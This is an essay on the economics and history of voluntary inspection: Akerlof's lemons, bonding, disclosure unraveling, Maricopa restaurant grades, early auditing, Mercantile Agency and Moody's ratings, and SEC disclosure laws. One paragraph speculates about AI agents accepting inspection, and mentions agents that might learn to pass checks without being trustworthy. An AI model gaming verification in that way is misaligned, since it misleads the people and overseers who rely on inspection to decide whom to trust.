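# Human institutions that accepted inspection to win trust, and what they suggest for AI agents

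## Why a party would open itself to inspection

Companies and governments often let outsiders inspect them, in many cases before any law requires it. A company hires an accountant to check its books because it wants investors. A borrower opens its finances to a rating agency, a factory admits an auditor who can certify its methods, and two hostile states let each other's officers count missiles. Inspection costs money and exposes facts the inspected party would rather keep private. The party accepts it because it wants money, business or restraint from someone who cannot otherwise tell whether it is sound or means what it promises. Most of the economic theory on this dates from the 1970s and early 1980s, and it starts from deals in which one side knows its own quality or intentions and the other does not.

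### Good deals that fail

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how much damage this imbalance can do. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, that an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car should then be sold. But buyers cannot tell one car from another, so all cars must have the same price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars worth more than that withdraw them, the average quality falls to 0.375, and buyers again refuse. The same thing happens at every price, so nothing sells. Buyers and sellers together lose an average of half a unit of value per car from trades that would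 have left both better off.

Insurers call this adverse selection. The terms on offer attract mainly the parties that the other side least wants to deal with. As health premiums rise, the people who still buy insurance are increasingly those who expect to be ill. Akerlof thought this helped explain why, in a 1956 American survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance but only 31% of those over 65 did.

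Honest sellers lose along with buyers because they cannot get a fair price for good products, so they have a reason to pay for proof of quality. Akerlof listed several institutions that provide it, including guarantees, brand names and professional licences. In India, the promoters of a new factory or plantation would take the venture to an established "managing agency", whose reputation reassured investors. Such reputations were scarce, so the agencies could charge for them. Akerlof also warned that these institutions tend to concentrate power in a few hands, which has bad effects of its own.

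### Legibility, disclosure and verification

The used-car buyer's problem is low legibility. Legibility is the degree to which outsiders can learn and check the facts about a party that matter to a deal. A party can raise it through disclosure, which means stating facts about itself, whether or not anyone checks them. Verification means that someone else checks those statements. What a party discloses and what a check finds can differ widely, even on trivial matters. When researchers for the UK's Food Standards Agency telephoned food businesses in England in autumn 2025, 86% said that they displayed their official hygiene rating where customers could see it, but mystery shoppers found a sticker at 70%.

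The political scientist James C. Scott popularised the word "legibility" in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), mostly to describe something that governments impose. States mapped fields, fixed surnames and standardised weights and measures because officials could not easily tax or conscript people they knew little about. Many villagers had good reason to stay illegible, and official records often left out the local knowledge that made a village or a forest work.

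A party that agrees to inspection as part of a bargain expects something in return, such as a loan, a sale or a rival's restraint. Because it wants to be trusted, it has reason to make the inspection convincing, while a party under compulsion may only want to get through it. Bargaining and compulsion can overlap, since a lender or a large customer can sometimes dictate terms about as firmly as a government.

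### Paying to tie one's own hands

A true statement about a firm today gives an investor little protection against what its manager does next year. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) treats this as an agency problem, in which one person engages another to act for him and delegates some of the decisions. An owner-manager who sells part of his firm to outsiders bears only a fraction of the cost of the luxuries he enjoys at the firm's expense, so he will enjoy more of them. Investors foresee this and pay less for their shares. The owner therefore bears the loss, and he would gain if he could credibly promise to limit this spending.

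Bonding means accepting a cost or constraint so that others will trust one's conduct. Jensen and Meckling gave as examples a contractual promise to have a public accountant audit the books, a guarantee against the manager's malfeasance, and limits on what the manager may decide. Besides any fees, such limits cost the profit from some opportunities the manager can no longer take.

Invented figures illustrate their reasoning about when bonding pays. Suppose a firm is worth 100 if the manager chooses a safe project, and 90 if he chooses a risky one that favours him at the lenders' expense. Lenders expect the risky choice and set their terms accordingly. If the manager can guarantee the safe project at a cost of 4, the firm is worth 96 and he buys the guarantee. At a cost of 12, the firm would be worth only 88, so he does not. If the lenders could monitor him themselves for 3, he would do better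 still to give them that right in the contract, because he bears the cost either way and they would charge him for the monitoring through the loan terms.

The same reasoning explains why a manager might volunteer for an audit. He already collects most of the figures for his own use, so he can produce accounts more cheaply than outsiders could, and an independent auditor then vouches for them. Some misconduct will remain, because eliminating it would cost more than it would save. The argument also assumes that investors, on average, correctly judge how the manager is likely to behave. If they expected him to behave better than he would, he could sell his shares at full price without an audit.

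### The unraveling argument

Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good news and bad news*, gave the strongest theoretical reason to expect parties to disclose information without being forced to. In Milgrom's sales model, buyers assume that any product information the salesman withholds is unfavourable. Once buyers think this way, almost every seller is worse off keeping quiet.

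Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller can prove its quality at no cost, and none can lie. Buyers pay what they believe a seller is worth. At first they assume a silent seller is average and offer 50, so every seller above 50 does better by disclosing. Those who stay silent range from 0 to 50 and average 25, so buyers cut their offer to 25, and the sellers above 25 disclose too.

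| Offer to a silent seller | Sellers who now disclose | Sellers still silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | above 50 | 0 to 50 |
| 25 | 25 to 50 | 0 to 25 |
| 12.5 | 12.5 to 25 | 0 to 12.5 |
| 6.25 | 6.25 to 12.5 | 0 to 6.25 |

This process, called unraveling, stops only at zero. Buyers treat silence as bad news, so all but the worst sellers choose to disclose. Buyers who understand the sellers' incentives can skip the intermediate rounds and immediately assume the worst of anyone who says nothing.

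The economist Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982 that a cost of disclosure stops this process early. Suppose each seller must pay 10 to prove its quality, and a seller of quality t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. If it discloses, it keeps t − 10. If it stays silent, buyers place it in a group that runs from 0 to t and offer the average, t/2. The two amounts are equal when t = 20, so sellers above 20 disclose and buyers offer the rest 10. The threshold in this example is always twice the cost, so a cost of 50 would keep even the best sellers silent.

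Silence is also safer for a party when others can't tell whether it has any evidence to show. Suppose that disclosure is free again, but that half of the sellers, good and bad alike, have no evidence of their own quality. Buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is hiding bad evidence or has none. They end up offering silent sellers about 41, so a seller with evidence of a quality below 41 can stay silent and receive the same offer as those with no evidence. A party may therefore gain by leaving its records incomplete, or by never commissioning a test.

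### What restaurants and test subjects did

Maricopa County, Arizona, created conditions close to those the theory assumes. Inspectors visit each restaurant twice a year without warning. From October 2011, they began every routine visit by asking the manager whether the restaurant would like a letter grade from A to D. If the manager agreed, the county posted the grade online and supplied a printed card; if not, the website showed "not participating". The grade was free, and a restaurant could not invent one because an official awarded it.

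In *Incomplete Disclosure* (2016), Bederson, Jin and colleagues collected the results of about 65,000 routine inspections under this system. Managers accepted a grade in only 58% of them. The county published the violations from every inspection, so the researchers could work out what grade a restaurant would have received when its manager declined one. Managers accepted a grade in 66% of the inspections that merited an A, 49% of those that merited a B, and 30% of those that merited a C or D. A disclosure cost would produce this pattern. But 49% of the restaurants that declined a grade would have received an A, so a diner who assumed that an ungraded restaurant had earned a poor grade would have been wrong about half the time.

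The cleanest restaurants also disclosed a little less often than those with a few minor faults. At their latest inspections, 60% of restaurants that qualified for an A with no violations had agreed to be graded, compared with 67% of those with a few minor violations. Bederson and colleagues think countersignaling explains this best. A restaurant with other evidence of quality, such as good customer reviews, can set itself apart from middling rivals by declining to be graded.

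Some features of the scheme made silence less damaging than it is in the theory. Managers had to choose before they knew the result, and the person with authority to agree was not always on site. Diners could also find the violations with one more click. Maricopa is therefore better evidence about low-stakes disclosure than about a borrower who refuses to show a bank its accounts. The study also recorded restaurants' choices but did not measure what diners believed.

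*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment on beliefs about disclosure, in which a sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Withholding was sensible because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback, and senders' expectations of how receivers would react were accurate on average. Feedback probably matters in real markets too. A bank with hundreds of borrowers soon learns what a missing balance sheet tends to mean, but a government negotiating its first treaty with a rival has no such series of cases to learn from.

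### Costs, partial adoption and gaming

The theory and the restaurant evidence suggest three things to look for wherever a party accepts inspection. One is what the party gives up, including the inspector's fee, staff time, some freedom of action and some secrecy. A party may accept inspection and still wish the practice had never begun. In the example with a disclosure cost of 10, every seller between 20 and 60 chooses to disclose, yet ends up with less than the 50 it would have received if nobody could disclose. It discloses because others do, and buyers would group it with the worst sellers if it stayed silent. The goods in that example sell either way, so disclosure only moves money between sellers and uses some up. In a market like Akerlof's, where trade would otherwise collapse, the same spending can create value.

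The benefits of inspection also need evidence. A well-known study concluded that restaurant hygiene grades, introduced in Los Angeles in 1998, had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined that finding with more data and better methods and did not support it.

Under partial adoption, some parties accept inspection and others stay out. English food businesses may choose whether to display their hygiene rating, and in late 2025 the Food Standards Agency's mystery shoppers found stickers at 81% of outlets with the top rating of 5, 51% of those rated 4 and 29% of the small number rated 3. In Wales and Northern Ireland, where the law requires display, they found stickers at 95% and 92% of outlets overall, with little difference between good and middling ones.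 Some parties that stay out have something to hide, but others find the cost too high or are well enough known to do without, so an outsider who treats them all as suspect will turn away some good partners.

Gaming an inspection means passing it without having the quality it is meant to show. The Food Standards Agency sent shoppers to 413 English outlets rated 0 to 2, the lowest ratings on the scale. Of the 71 that displayed a sticker, only one showed a valid rating. Most of the other stickers appeared to come from an earlier inspection. Some owners may have left an old sticker up without meaning to deceive anyone, but it still misled customers. The inspections may all have been sound, and the weakness lay in what happened between visits.

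AI agents are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, accounts or other systems. They may come to face the same problem when they deal with one another on behalf of different owners. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, has argued that AI systems could coordinate far more easily than people do. It is unclear whether such agents would open themselves to inspection in order to cooperate, as borrowers and rival states have done. It is also unclear whether the resulting trust would last, given the burdens of inspection, the agents that refused it and the agents that learned to pass without being trustworthy.

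## Audits and credit ratings before any law required them, to 1934

If companies accept audits to reassure the people who supply their money, audits should be much older than the laws that demand them. Watts and Zimmerman (1983), in *Agency Problems, Auditing, and the Theory of the Firm*, tested this against historical evidence from the English merchant guilds of the eleventh century to 1934, when the United States set up the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to regulate its stock markets. They concluded that auditing grew out of private contracts and that lawmakers mostly adopted an existing practice.

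On medieval British estates, an auditor listened while someone read out the steward's accounts, and checked on the lord's behalf that the steward had not been careless or dishonest. The London financiers who backed the first English colonies in America needed a similar check on people thousands of miles away, so they sent auditors across the Atlantic. These audits did not always help. According to the University of Alabama's *Founding Fathers Were Among First Auditors*, the Pilgrims in Massachusetts had a business manager whose own trading post always made more money than the one he ran for them. An auditor came from England, examined the books, found nothing wrong, and went into business with him.

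British companies at first relied on their own shareholders to audit them. An act of 1845 offered model rules that gave a company two auditors, each owning at least one share, since a shareholder had his own money to protect. The two could hire a professional accountant at the company's expense, and over the following decades professionals replaced shareholders as auditors. *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence* (Edwards and West, 2021) reports that by 1886 professionally qualified accountants examined the books of 725 of the 943 companies on British stock exchanges whose auditors are known, or 77%. Parliament did not require limited companies to use qualified accountants until 1947. Auditing itself was not entirely voluntary, however. According to *The history of auditing*, an introductory article, an act of 1844 had already required companies to give their shareholders an audited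 statement, although the auditor did not have to be independent until 1900.

Edwards and West also doubt that investors were the main beneficiaries. They found 69 British companies, including 22 railways and 17 banks, that paid for a "continuous audit" in the second half of the nineteenth century. An outside accountant checked the books throughout the year, often for around £300, when the average annual wage was below £50. Directors used these audits mainly to monitor employees, and some also asked the auditor for advice on running the business. Sir John Easthope, a former railway chairman, told a parliamentary committee in 1849 that he would rather have no audit than a "delusive" one by an auditor who depended on the directors. Some companies hired auditors for reasons that had little to do with investors, so a high rate of auditing is weaker evidence of bonding than it looks.

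### What an auditor does

A hypothetical trading company's balance sheet shows 20,000 in the bank, 50,000 of stock in the warehouse and 30,000 that customers owe, against debts of 40,000. On these figures, the company is worth 60,000. An auditor needs to find out whether the assets exist and belong to the company, and whether the company has left out any debts.

Cash is the easiest item to check. The auditor asks the bank to state the balance and any loans in a letter. The bank must send it straight to the auditor, because someone at the company could alter it. The auditor also writes to some or all of the customers and asks whether they owe the amounts in the ledger. At the warehouse, the auditor watches the staff count the stock, recounts some of it, and compares the values in the accounts with suppliers' invoices. Debts the company has left out of its accounts are harder to find, because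 the ledger has no entry to check. One method is to look at the company's payments in the weeks after the accounts closed, since some will settle bills from the previous year.

A ledger usually has too many entries to check them all, so the auditor takes a sample. For each sampled sale, the auditor looks for the customer's order and the shipping record, to find sales that never happened. The auditor also picks some shipping records and looks for them in the ledger, to find sales that the company left out.

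Whether a random sample catches false entries depends more on how common they are than on the size of the sample. If one entry in 20 is false and an auditor checks 60 at random, the chance of missing every false entry is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5%. If only one entry in 500 is false, the chance rises to 89%. A sample can easily miss a single large invented entry, so auditors also examine the biggest entries individually.

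Auditors can check a company's accounts because most transactions leave a record with someone else, whose interests often conflict with the company's. A customer who owes 500 has no reason to confirm a debt of 5,000. A manager who invents a sale must also invent an order and a shipping record, explain why the stock has not shrunk, and find a customer willing to lie about the debt. The auditor does not have to trust the manager unless the manager and the outsiders are colluding. This method is much weaker for figures that no outsider records, such as how fast a locomotive is wearing out or how likely a struggling customer is to pay.

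American auditors in the early twentieth century often skipped some of these steps. Attending the stock count and writing to customers became standard only after the discovery in 1938 of a fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins involving nonexistent stock and customer debts.

### American companies before the SEC

The accounting writer Paul Clikeman notes that around 1901 neither the US government nor the stock exchanges required industrial companies to publish audited accounts, and few companies disclosed their finances voluntarily. In *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act*, Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues (2021) measured how much company practice changed before the law did. They gathered the surviving annual reports of 1,528 American public companies up to 1940, converted the scans to text, and searched for auditors' statements.

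In 1900, fewer than 30% of the companies had an audit. The share rose steadily to about 80% in 1933, just before the SEC, under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, made audits compulsory for listed companies. Bourveau and colleagues estimate that this requirement raised the audit rate by at most 8 percentage points above the existing trend.

Some of the earlier increase happened under pressure. From April 1932, the New York Stock Exchange asked companies that wanted a listing to commit to annual audits. Adoption by existing companies had begun to speed up in 1929, the year of the stock market crash, and audits also tended to spread after accounting scandals. The figures leave out companies that published no annual report. These companies were probably among the least likely to have an auditor, so the audit rate among all public companies in 1900 may have been even lower.

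The companies in the sample used 124 auditing firms, and the ten largest did 68% of the work. Price Waterhouse alone had 23% in 1927. Bourveau and colleagues studied what companies looked for by comparing the auditor each one hired with all the others it could have hired. Companies tended to choose firms that had many clients and did not depend heavily on a few of them. They also favoured auditors with an office nearby and experience in their industry. If anything, these preferences were stronger before 1934 than afterwards. Some of the apparent preference for large firms arises because a firm with more clients appears more often in the data, but this does not explain why companies preferred auditors whose business was more evenly spread.

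### Why an auditor might resist the client who pays

A company that wants investors to believe its accounts has good reason to prefer an auditor with many clients. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, explained why in 1981, and *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) sets out her reasoning. She assumed that an auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years, because the auditor has to learn the business. The current auditor can then charge somewhat more than its own costs, because a rival would have to pay the start-up cost too.

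Suppose the first year costs the auditor 120 and each later year costs 80. The auditor can charge 90 in later years and expects to keep the client for four of them, for a total surplus of 40, ignoring interest. Firms competing for the client will give up that surplus in advance by cutting the first-year fee to 80, which is 40 below cost. If the client leaves after that year, the auditor has lost 40, so the client can put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave.

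But the auditor also expects a surplus from its other clients. Suppose it has 50 clients of equal value and would lose all of them if anyone discovered that it had covered up for one. By covering up, it keeps one client but puts all 50 at risk, so it gains only if the chance of discovery is below one in 50. An auditor with three clients would gain as long as the chance was below one in three. The surplus from all its clients acts as collateral that the auditor forfeits if someone exposes the cover-up, and a large firm has more to forfeit.

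Simunic and Stein pointed out that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall in this way. DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the chance that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Fear of losing clients gives an auditor a clear reason to report a breach, but Simunic and Stein said the argument left it unclear how the size of this collateral affects the chance of discovering one. Edwards and West cite critics who object, more basically, that an auditor is another agent with its own interests and faces the same temptations as the manager.

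The example assumed that all clients were worth the same, but an auditor has much more to lose from offending a client that pays a large part of its fees. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of American audit firms' local offices, found signs that auditors were stricter with such clients. Among companies that might have been in financial trouble, auditors were more likely to warn publicly that a large client might not survive. Larger clients also left themselves less room to adjust their reported earnings. These findings fit the idea that auditors protect their reputations, since large clients attract more attention when they fail. That idea also implies that auditors have less to fear from a failure that few people will notice.

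### Companies without auditors

The companies that never adopted audits in the years Bourveau and colleagues studied were, on average, considerably larger and more profitable than the rest and more likely to pay dividends. Some were exempt from the 1934 requirement and others ignored it. Their shares were harder to trade than those of companies with auditors.

Bourveau and colleagues think the two groups served different investors. A company that needed to raise money, or whose shareholders expected to buy and sell often, had reason to pay for an audit. A large company that financed itself from its profits had less to gain. Its shareholders may have cared mostly about the dividend, and they didn't need an audit to confirm they had received it. This explanation fits the bonding theory well.

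Other companies refused audits for worse reasons. Ivar Kreuger's conglomerate, Kreuger & Toll, resisted them while it ran a pyramid scheme, and it went bankrupt in 1932. An investor in 1930 who knew only that a large, apparently profitable company had no auditor could not have told whether it was hiding fraud.

The effect of audits on the companies that had them is harder to determine. Before 1934, companies that chose audits had the most easily traded shares, but perhaps companies with easily traded shares were more likely to hire auditors. The new law offered a better test because it forced audits on companies that had not wanted them. Bourveau and colleagues found no significant improvement in these companies' market value or in how easily their shares traded, compared with companies that already had auditors.

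Perhaps audits had little value, or perhaps the companies that would gain most from them had already bought them, leaving only those that would gain least. The law might also have increased trust in all audited companies at once, and a comparison between them would miss that effect. Bourveau and colleagues consider this last explanation less likely because shares outside the regulated exchanges followed similar trends.

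Evidence from the 1929 crash is more favourable but disputed. Barton and Waymire (2004), in *Investor protection under unregulated financial reporting*, studied 540 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange in October 1929 and found that share prices fell less that month at companies with better financial reporting. In a published discussion of the paper, Leftwich (2004) accepted that managers' incentives helped explain who reported well, but called the finding about the crash questionable because of limits in the theory and the tests. Cautious managers may keep good accounts and also run companies that hold up better in a crisis, in which case the accounts did not protect anyone. One month is also a short period to judge by, and Harold Bierman of Cornell University notes that the market's largest losses came over the following two years.

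In 1933 a leader of New York's accountants told Congress that 85% of the companies on the New York exchange already had audits. Senator Gore observed that this had not prevented the crash. An audit can show that accounts describe a company fairly, but investors may still pay far too much for its shares.

### How auditors came to promise less

As more people relied on audits, auditors faced a growing risk of lawsuits from people other than their clients. In early 1924 the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. examined the books of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer in New York, and certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of $1,070,715.26. Touche knew that the company would show the balance sheet to banks and other creditors, according to Quimbee's summary of *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*. Much of the money listed as owed by customers was fictitious, and the company was insolvent.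 It soon went bankrupt, and Ultramares, a lender that had relied on the balance sheet, sued the auditors. Time magazine reported that accountants across the profession watched the case closely.

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) held for New York's highest court that Ultramares could not sue the auditors for ordinary negligence because it had no contract with them. Otherwise, he wrote, a careless mistake could expose an accountant to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors* quotes this passage and reports that the decision overrode a jury award of $187,576. But Cardozo left the auditors open to a claim of fraud, and he treated very serious negligence as possible evidence of it. An auditor who signed a statement without any real basis for believing it could still be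 liable to people with whom the auditor had no contract.

The auditors had won on negligence, but the case showed how much more investors expected from an audit than auditors thought they were providing. Auditors responded by narrowing their statements. Touche had certified that, in its opinion, Stern's balance sheet gave a "true and correct view" of the company's condition. Bourveau and colleagues found that over the next few years, American auditors increasingly replaced statements about a company's financial position with an opinion that its accounts followed accepted accounting principles. One auditor made this change in its statements for the same company between 1932 and 1935.

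Audit statements also became about 50% longer, but the time auditors took to sign them did not clearly change, so the longer statements probably did not involve much more work. Their wording grew more uniform, which made them easier to compare but left less room for remarks about a particular company.

The Ultramares ruling was only one cause of the new wording. The Securities Act of 1933 let investors sue auditors for negligence without a contract, and auditors feared further regulation. They had also been working with the New York Stock Exchange on common accounting practices since the 1920s. In February 1933, nine of the largest audit firms wrote to the exchange to argue for less verification than it had in mind. The new wording spread even among companies outside the SEC's reach, so the 1934 act does not explain it. An auditor's signature gave investors a narrower assurance in 1935 than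 it had a few years before, which shows that inspectors have some control over what their approval means.

### Traders who had no say

An audit begins with the company's consent, but a lender can also learn about a borrower from other people. After the American financial crisis of 1837, many merchants wanted a better way to judge distant customers who asked for goods on credit. Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant and abolitionist whose business had failed in the crisis, founded the Mercantile Agency in New York in 1841 to sell merchants information about those customers.

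Bunk's *Rate the Room*, a book excerpt on early credit rating, describes how Tappan's agency worked. Confidential correspondents in towns across the country reported by post on the character and standing of local merchants. Clerks in New York copied and edited the letters into reports, which subscribers could consult when they received an order from a trader they did not know. The agency had 133 subscribers by August 1841, most of them in dry goods.

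To win customers, he offered them a free test. A merchant could bring a list of his bad debts since 1841 and see what the agency had recorded about each debtor at the time of the sale. This was a sensible way to check whether the agency would have spotted bad customers. But it could not show how many good customers the agency had wrongly marked down, so an agency that rated every trader a bad risk would also have passed.

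The traders it reported on did not hire the agency and could not avoid its scrutiny by refusing to cooperate. Grinder and Cooper (2017) recount that some merchants complained of a "system of espionage". The agency grew slowly at first because the economy was poor, and it did not catch on in the South until Tappan retired in 1849. His successors were less committed to abolition and found it easier to do business there. The firm became R. G. Dun & Co. in 1859 and later part of Dun & Bradstreet.

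The agency made traders easier to judge, but the traders themselves did nothing to guarantee their conduct. They did not choose whether the agency reported on them, so weak traders could not stay out. But the agency's errors were harder to catch than an auditor's. A company under audit knows who is examining it and can dispute a finding, while a trader might never learn why New York merchants had stopped giving him credit.

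### John Moody's grades

Investors in railroad bonds had plenty of information, but few of them could make sense of it. American corporate debt grew from $2 billion in 1880 to $15 billion in 1910, and railroads dominated the market. Several publishers sold thick annual manuals of company accounts, at around $12 a volume, to readers who knew how to analyse them. John Moody published one of these until the financial panic of 1907 forced him to sell the business. In April 1909 he published a book that graded nearly 1,300 railroad bonds on a scale from Aaa down to E.

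Moody based his grades mainly on what he called the factor of safety, the share of a railroad's earnings left after it had paid the interest on a bond and on any bonds with an earlier claim. If a railroad has $10 million a year available for interest and owes $2 million on its first-ranking bonds and $3 million on its second, the factor of safety is 80% for the first and 50% for the second. Moody calculated the factor from about ten years of earnings. His income came from readers, not from railroads or advertising. In the 1970s, rating agencies began charging the issuers of the bonds they rated.

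Today a rating can affect a bond's price simply because regulations or fund rules forbid some investors to hold bonds below a certain grade. No such rules existed in 1909, so Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, could test whether investors learn anything useful from the grades themselves. They collected weekly prices for the year before and the year after Moody's book appeared, and looked for railroads whose grades would have surprised investors.

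A bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price, and investors demand a higher yield on bonds they think are riskier. Bernstein and colleagues sorted the railroads into four groups by average yield before April 1909. Investors evidently saw the railroads in a group as similar risks. If Moody graded a railroad below the typical grade for its group, the researchers counted this as an unfavourable surprise. They then compared its yields over time with those of railroads that received the same grade without such a surprise.

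The difference in yields between the two sets of railroads was stable in the year before publication, began to widen soon after the book came out, and levelled off after about six months. Depending on the version of the analysis, an unfavourable surprise raised yields by 14 to 26 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, relative to other bonds. The effect was modest, but it cost bondholders money. A bond that pays $49 a year indefinitely is worth $1,000 at a yield of 4.9%, and about $961 if the yield rises by 20 basis points.

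Other news might have affected the railroads with surprising grades at the same time. To guard against this, Bernstein and colleagues also compared bonds of the same railroad, only some of which had received an unexpectedly low grade, and found a similar effect. Moody may have expected trouble, but he relied mostly on accounts that ended in June 1908, and yields did not move until readers could see his grades.

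The effect was about 30 basis points for railroads with no leading financiers on their boards and close to zero for those with at least three. Investors apparently put less weight on Moody's opinion when prominent bankers were already monitoring a railroad and lending it their reputations.

### Simple grades for public facts

The grades also seem to have made bonds easier to trade. A dealer offers to buy a bond at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one, and the difference is the bid-ask spread. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that the other trader knows more than they do. If grades narrow that gap in knowledge, the spread on graded bonds should fall.

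Moody concentrated on the railroads that interested investors most, so a direct comparison of graded and ungraded bonds would mislead. But he graded every bond of each railroad he covered. Many large railroads had taken over smaller lines whose obscure bonds were still outstanding, and Moody graded these only because the parent railroad had also issued better-known bonds. Similar bonds from less prominent railroads often went ungraded. Bernstein and colleagues therefore used the average yield on a railroad's other bonds to predict whether Moody would grade a given bond, and compared the spreads on that basis.

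Spreads on graded bonds fell by about half a percentage point relative to ungraded ones in a simple comparison, and by about three percentage points with this method. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The second estimate is larger than the usual spread on a graded bond (only 1.1%). It applies mainly to obscure bonds, which already had very wide spreads, and gives little information about famous ones. It also depends on a small comparison group, since Moody had left only about 7% of the bonds in this part of the study ungraded.

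Moody had very little private information. The average factor of safety alone had a correlation of 85% with a railroad's average grade, and a few public measures together explained more than 80% of the differences in grades between railroads. Anyone with a rival's manual and enough time could have worked out most of the grades. Moody had explained his method in a book in 1906, yet the market reacted in 1909, when he did the calculations for every bond and summarized each result in a few letters.

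Investors could now compare hundreds of bonds at a glance. From November 1909, *The Ticker*, a popular investment magazine, printed tables listing bonds by Moody's grade alongside their yields, so readers could look for bargains. Single-bond trades, the smallest available, also became more common among the obscure bonds Moody had graded. This suggests that smaller investors were among those who benefited, although the evidence is weaker than it is for spreads. A company can remain hard to judge even after years of public disclosure if few people have the time or skill to use the information.

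A grade could also move prices simply because people believed it. Bernstein and colleagues answer that if the grades had misled investors, yields should have drifted back as the truth emerged, and a year later they had not. But many railroad bonds ran for decades, so one year is a short time to judge by. Studies over longer periods found that agencies' ratings predicted defaults, but not much better than the yields investors were already demanding.

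Investment bankers were openly hostile to the grades, which weakened their advantage over ordinary customers. Moody recalled an old Wall Street trader warning him that if too many facts got out, "you will be spoiling our game". The railroads could not veto their grades and, like Tappan's traders, had not asked to be graded. But Moody could grade them only because they had already disclosed their accounts.

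Rival publishers copied the idea. Poor's began to publish ratings in 1916, Standard Statistics in 1922 and Fitch in 1923, and all three sold them to investors. In the autumn of 1931, the US Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, ruled that they could carry highly rated bonds in their accounts at their original book value but had to mark lower-rated ones down to the market price. Bond prices had fallen heavily, so a bank now had a reason to prefer a highly rated bond even if it thought the rating was wrong.

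## Compulsory disclosure and the firms that avoided it, from 1934

Most American public companies already had auditors in 1933, when Congress began to make disclosure compulsory. The Securities Act of that year covered the sale of new securities. A company that offered shares or bonds to the public had to register them and publish a prospectus with audited accounts, and investors could sue over false statements in it. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covered the years afterwards, while the securities changed hands. It created the SEC and gave companies on the stock exchanges four continuing duties:

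- register their securities, with details of the business, its finances and its largest shareholders
- file regular reports, including audited annual accounts
- tell shareholders before a vote who the candidates for the board were and what senior managers earned
- report the holdings and trades of directors, officers and large shareholders.

The rule-makers also considered having federal employees audit the accounts. According to Bourveau and colleagues, leading auditors talked the rule-makers out of it by arguing that the profession already had the expertise and independence, and that a federal auditor would be expensive. Companies therefore kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

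### Arguments for and against compulsion

One argument for compulsion is that disclosure helps people who don't pay for it. Investors can use a steel company's accounts to learn something about other steel companies. Suppose that publishing the accounts costs the company 10, raises its own value by 8, and is worth 5 to investors in its rivals. The total benefit of 13 exceeds the cost, but the company doesn't publish because it would gain only 8. A law can also impose a common format, so that investors can compare companies.

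Penalties for lying are another reason for compulsory disclosure. A shareholder who sues a dishonest manager pays for the lawsuit but shares any gain with all the other shareholders, so each would rather wait for someone else to sue. A regulator doesn't have this problem, and because it handles only securities cases, it may be better than a judge or jury at spotting fraud.

The economist George Stigler argued that contracts, lawsuits and the need for a good reputation already led companies to disclose whatever was worth disclosing. If a company kept something back, the information was probably costly to produce, of little use to investors, or useful to competitors. Compulsory disclosure would then either change nothing or make companies reveal too much. In 1964 he compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from after the Second World War, and found that buyers of the later ones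 had done little better relative to the market. In 1973 George Benston, an accounting scholar, tested the 1934 act by comparing companies that had published their sales figures before it with companies that had not. He found no sign that investors had gained from the new requirement.

Other researchers disputed both studies. Bourveau and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Binz and Graham, who used better data and found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements once the SEC existed. That suggests investors had begun to take the announcements more seriously. But Bourveau and colleagues themselves found that the 1934 audit mandate changed little, which supports the sceptics.

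### The over-the-counter companies of 1964

A gap in the 1934 act later made a better test possible. The act's continuing duties applied to companies listed on the exchanges, but many companies' shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. An over-the-counter company that had made a large public offering since 1936 had to register and file reports, but it did not have to give shareholders details before votes or report insiders' trades. A company that had made no such offering had none of these four duties, however large it was.

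When the SEC examined a sample of over-the-counter companies in 1962, more than a quarter had given shareholders no financial report that year. Of the requests for votes in board elections, 73% did not name the candidates and 95% did not disclose managers' pay. Many of these companies were big enough to list on an exchange, and people widely believed that they chose not to in order to avoid the disclosure rules. In 1964 Congress extended all four duties of listed companies to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders. The shareholder threshold later fell to 500.

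Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, collected weekly prices for 1,196 of these companies from *Barron's*, a financial newspaper. They sorted the companies by how much the law was likely to affect them. The returns below are in excess of the interest on Treasury bills and run from January 1963, before Congress took up the bill, to November 1965, when nearly all the affected companies had registered.

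| Over-the-counter companies | Duties before | Duties after | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, not filing with the SEC | none | four | 55.9% |
| Large, already filing | two | four | 43.8% |
| Small, not filing | none | none | 38.0% |
| Small, already filing | two | two | 31.7% |

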